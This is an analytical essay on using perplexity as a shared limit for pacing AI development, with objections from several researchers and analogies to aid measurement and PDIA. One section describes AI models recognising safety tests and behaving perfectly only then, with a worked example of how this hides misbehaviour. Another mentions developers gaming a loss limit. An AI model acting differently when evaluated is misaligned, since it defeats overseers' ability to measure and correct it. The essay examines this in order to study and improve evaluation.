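In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using a number to decide when developers should slow down. Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the calculation uses the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next:

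Loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct piece)

Perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one-half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Better prediction lowers both numbers.

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in predicting text. He suggests that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. A shared number appeals to competitors who don't trust one another, much as uniform rules for cost-benefit analysis appealed to a government tired of the dispute between the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation.

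The number depends partly on how a model splits text, a problem those agencies would have recognised. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,400. If one splits the passage into 1,400 pieces and the other into 1,750, their average losses are 1.0 and 0.8, so the second looks better. Developers could avoid this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, but they would also have to test their models on the same text.

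Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's figures, but he had three objections to basing a limit on perplexity. The first was that perplexity ignores reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, though o3 was more capable.

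Kaplan's second objection was that developers could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, illustrate the same point with a model that never uses the letter Z. A developer could surely make such a model extremely capable. It would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit while being as useful as any other model.

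The third objection was that developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of AI acting against human intentions. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, penalising progress on one task should likewise push effort towards the other. Measurement in aid mostly drew effort towards what people counted, but here it could push effort into the less measured and possibly more dangerous part of training. No developer has yet worked under such a limit, so this remains a forecast.

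Kaplan wants to keep the measure but add others, such as a model's overall ability after training, its ability to avoid monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This fits the prediction that measurement spreads, since Kaplan responds to a flawed indicator by proposing more indicators, but it doesn't show that the spread is harmful. Larsen and colleagues think a simple limit on perplexity would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing development. Similarly, USAID might have been better off with a few flawed indicators than with none, and part of its trouble was that it had so many.

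People working on AI also found the weaknesses unusually fast. Pachocki listed several in his original proposal, including the difficulty of comparing developers and the neglect of progress outside pretraining. Kaplan replied 12 days later. By contrast, DFID's offices had been bidding for money by promising results for about four years before its watchdog published a full review of the problems. But quick objections may not change what governments and companies eventually adopt.

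### Safety research that nobody can score

Some AI safety research is easy to check. Researchers can hide sabotage in a program and see whether a monitoring system finds it. There is no comparable test for other questions, such as whether an argument about the motives of a future AI system is sound. In a 2025 essay on whether AI could safely take over alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats conceptual work of this kind as harder to evaluate than experiments. If AI speeds up experiments much more than conceptual work, developers may end up with excellent tools for catching the kinds of failure they already know how to test for.

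Even measurable behaviour can be measured wrongly if a model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of ordinary tasks, but recognises half of all safety tests and behaves perfectly in those. The tests will show misbehaviour in 5 percent of cases. If the next version recognises 90 percent of tests, they will show only 1 percent, though it still misbehaves in 10 percent of ordinary tasks. Pachocki expects models to recognise tests more often as they improve, and the main current methods of checking alignment to get worse.

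An AI model may recognise that it is being evaluated and behave differently as a result. Aid agencies rarely had this problem, because interventions such as bed nets can't do that. The closest parallel is a government that passes a law to satisfy donors and then ignores it. Donors could visit the ministry and see that nothing had changed, but safety researchers may not have an equally good way to look inside a model.

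None of this shows that conceptual safety research is already falling behind. Researchers could test the prediction by inserting errors into unpublished safety papers, half in experiments and half in conceptual arguments, and measuring how many of each kind successive AI models found. If models improved equally fast at finding both, the prediction would look much weaker. However, the test would cover only errors that researchers knew how to invent, and the most dangerous error in a safety argument may be one that no expert has thought of.

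### What hits-based giving and PDIA could fix

Hits-based giving suggests that developers and foundations should support safety research even when it will probably fail and can't produce a benchmark score. A funder could set aside part of its budget for conceptual work and let knowledgeable people choose the projects, without requiring measurable results each year. Some hard-to-check work would then not have to compete directly with projects that can show a rising score.

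The funder would have trouble telling good projects from bad ones. Karnofsky's approach depends on eventually recognising a few huge successes, but a success in AI safety may be a disaster that never happens. The funder would have to judge whether the disaster would have happened without the project, and similar judgements were already hard for pledges to free hens from cages. A portfolio of 100 failed projects might mean the funder chose badly, or that the problem is extremely difficult.

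Hits-based giving would be dangerous as a rule for releasing AI systems. A foundation that makes a bad grant usually loses only the money, so one great success can make up for many failures. A developer that releases ten risky systems can't assume the same, because one could do more harm than the other nine do good. The approach also can't easily guide reinforcement learning, because a model learns nothing from problems it always fails, and those may be the ones most worth solving.

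PDIA is better suited to correcting proxies. For example, a hospital that uses AI to write discharge instructions could start with a problem its nurses have noticed, such as patients coming back because they took the wrong dose, rather than train the system on a fixed rubric. Every two weeks, the nurses would phone some patients, find out what had confused them and change the instructions. They would soon notice if the system was producing longer instructions that met every criterion but left patients more confused.

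This depends on people being able to spot mistakes quickly and correct them. A nurse can phone a patient the next week to check on them, but a finance ministry may wait ten years to learn whether a tax reform worked. By then the AI system that recommended it will be long out of date. The people adjusting the system also need the power to act on what they find, which the Ghanaian budget team lacked when senior officials turned out to be the cause of its problem.

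Repeated correction can become another search for a good score. If the nurses keep changing the system until patients stop complaining, its letters may reassure patients without helping them, unless the nurses also check who returns to hospital. Christiano worries that the same thing could happen on a larger scale, with fixing proxies becoming too complicated for people, who then hand that work over to trial and error as well. He also points out that a society good at fixing small failures may get no medium-sized warning before a catastrophic one.
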